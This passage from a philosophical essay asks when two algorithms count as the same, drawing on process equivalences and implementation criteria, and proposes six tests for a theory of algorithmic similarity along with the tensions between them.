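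The spectrum is less useful for ordinary algorithms. If each action can lead to only one state, trace equivalence, bisimulation and every equivalence between them agree. A normal sorting program is deterministic in this sense, so whether it is equivalent to another depends on which steps count as actions. Mergesort and insertion sort are the same process if only the input and the output count, but different processes if every comparison counts. Counting every comparison also separates two mergesorts that make their comparisons in a different order. Process theory has precise ways to hide some steps and keep others, but it can't determine which steps belong to the method.

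### Six tests

Philosophers have also published criteria for theories of implementation. Besides asking that an account exclude the rock and not presuppose minds, Sprevak asks that it be clear, partly so that implementation does not end up as a basic ingredient of the universe alongside particles and forces. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) gives six criteria: an account should be objective, help to explain what systems do, count the right things as computing, exclude the wrong things, allow for computing incorrectly, and distinguish kinds of computing system.

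These lists are about physical systems, so they offer little help in comparing two programs. Curtis-Trudel (2020) argues in *Why do we need a theory of implementation?* that one account cannot cover both mathematical and physical computation. If so, a theory of algorithmic similarity would need one part for implementation and another for comparison. Together, the criteria and the three precedents suggest six tests.

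1. **Exclude the rock.** A rock should not count as running a chess program just because somebody can label its states to fit.
2. **Include ordinary computers.** A laptop should count as running mergesort even while its operating system moves the list around in memory, and a single faulty bit should not change that.
3. **Survive re-encoding.** Writing numbers in binary instead of decimal, or swapping the voltages that stand for 0 and 1, should not by itself produce a new algorithm.
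4. **Separate different methods for one function.** At the very least, the theory should distinguish the sieve of Eratosthenes from AKS.
5. **Handle gradual series.** Many small changes should be able to add up to a large one without contradiction.
6. **Predict something new.** Knowing that two systems are similar should tell us something we did not use to establish it.

The last test is Carnap's condition of fruitfulness. Suppose we have watched an unknown sorting program run only on shuffled lists. Insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 shuffled items, and selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest item left, needs 499,500. If the items are already in order, insertion sort needs only 999, while selection sort still needs 499,500. A good measure of similarity, applied to the runs on shuffled lists, should let us predict which of these two counts to expect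 from the unknown program on the ordered list. A measure based only on how running time grows on shuffled lists would fail, because both methods' running times grow with the square of the list's length.

### Tests that pull against each other

A theory can easily exclude the rock if its standard is so strict that it also excludes laptops. To include a laptop with occasional faults, the theory has to tolerate some incorrect transitions, but the more it tolerates, the more easily the rock qualifies too. If an automaton alternates between two states, even a system that flickers randomly between them will be in the expected state about half the time. The theory can therefore permit only a small share of errors, and how small may depend on the automaton.

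The requirement that re-encoding preserve an algorithm also conflicts with the requirement to exclude the rock, since Putnam's labels re-encode the rock's states. It conflicts with the requirement to separate methods too. Suppose a machine stores powers of two by their exponents, so that 8 and 4 are stored as 3 and 2. To multiply 8 by 4, it adds 3 and 2 and gets 5, which stands for 32. If re-encoding never changes an algorithm, the machine is doing ordinary multiplication in another notation. But if the stored numbers are taken at face value, it is doing ordinary addition, so addition and multiplication would be the same algorithm.

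A natural solution is to limit how much work decoding may take, as Kosoy does. Finding the exponent of a power of two in binary only requires counting zeros, but for most other numbers, finding a logarithm accurately takes more work than the multiplication it is supposed to replace. With such a limit, the verdict would depend on which numbers the machine has to handle, which is defensible but not what people had in mind when they asked whether two methods are the same.

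A theory cannot both separate different methods and handle gradual series if sameness has to be an exact yes-or-no relation with no surprising boundaries. Process theorists ran into this problem with random processes. Bisimulation separates a machine that picks window seats with probability 0.5 from one that picks them with probability 0.5001, a distinction that is useless to an engineer who can only estimate such numbers. They responded by defining distances under which these two machines are very close. A distance between algorithms could meet both requirements in the same way, though Doubrovinski's would not, because its small steps never add up to a large distance.

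Requiring a theory to make predictions makes it harder to settle on a single similarity relation, because different predictions call for different groupings. Mergesort should be grouped with heapsort to predict running time on long lists, but not to predict what happens when a merge goes wrong. Programmers can choose whichever grouping they need, but functionalists would have to say which one matters for having a mind without appealing to anybody's purposes.
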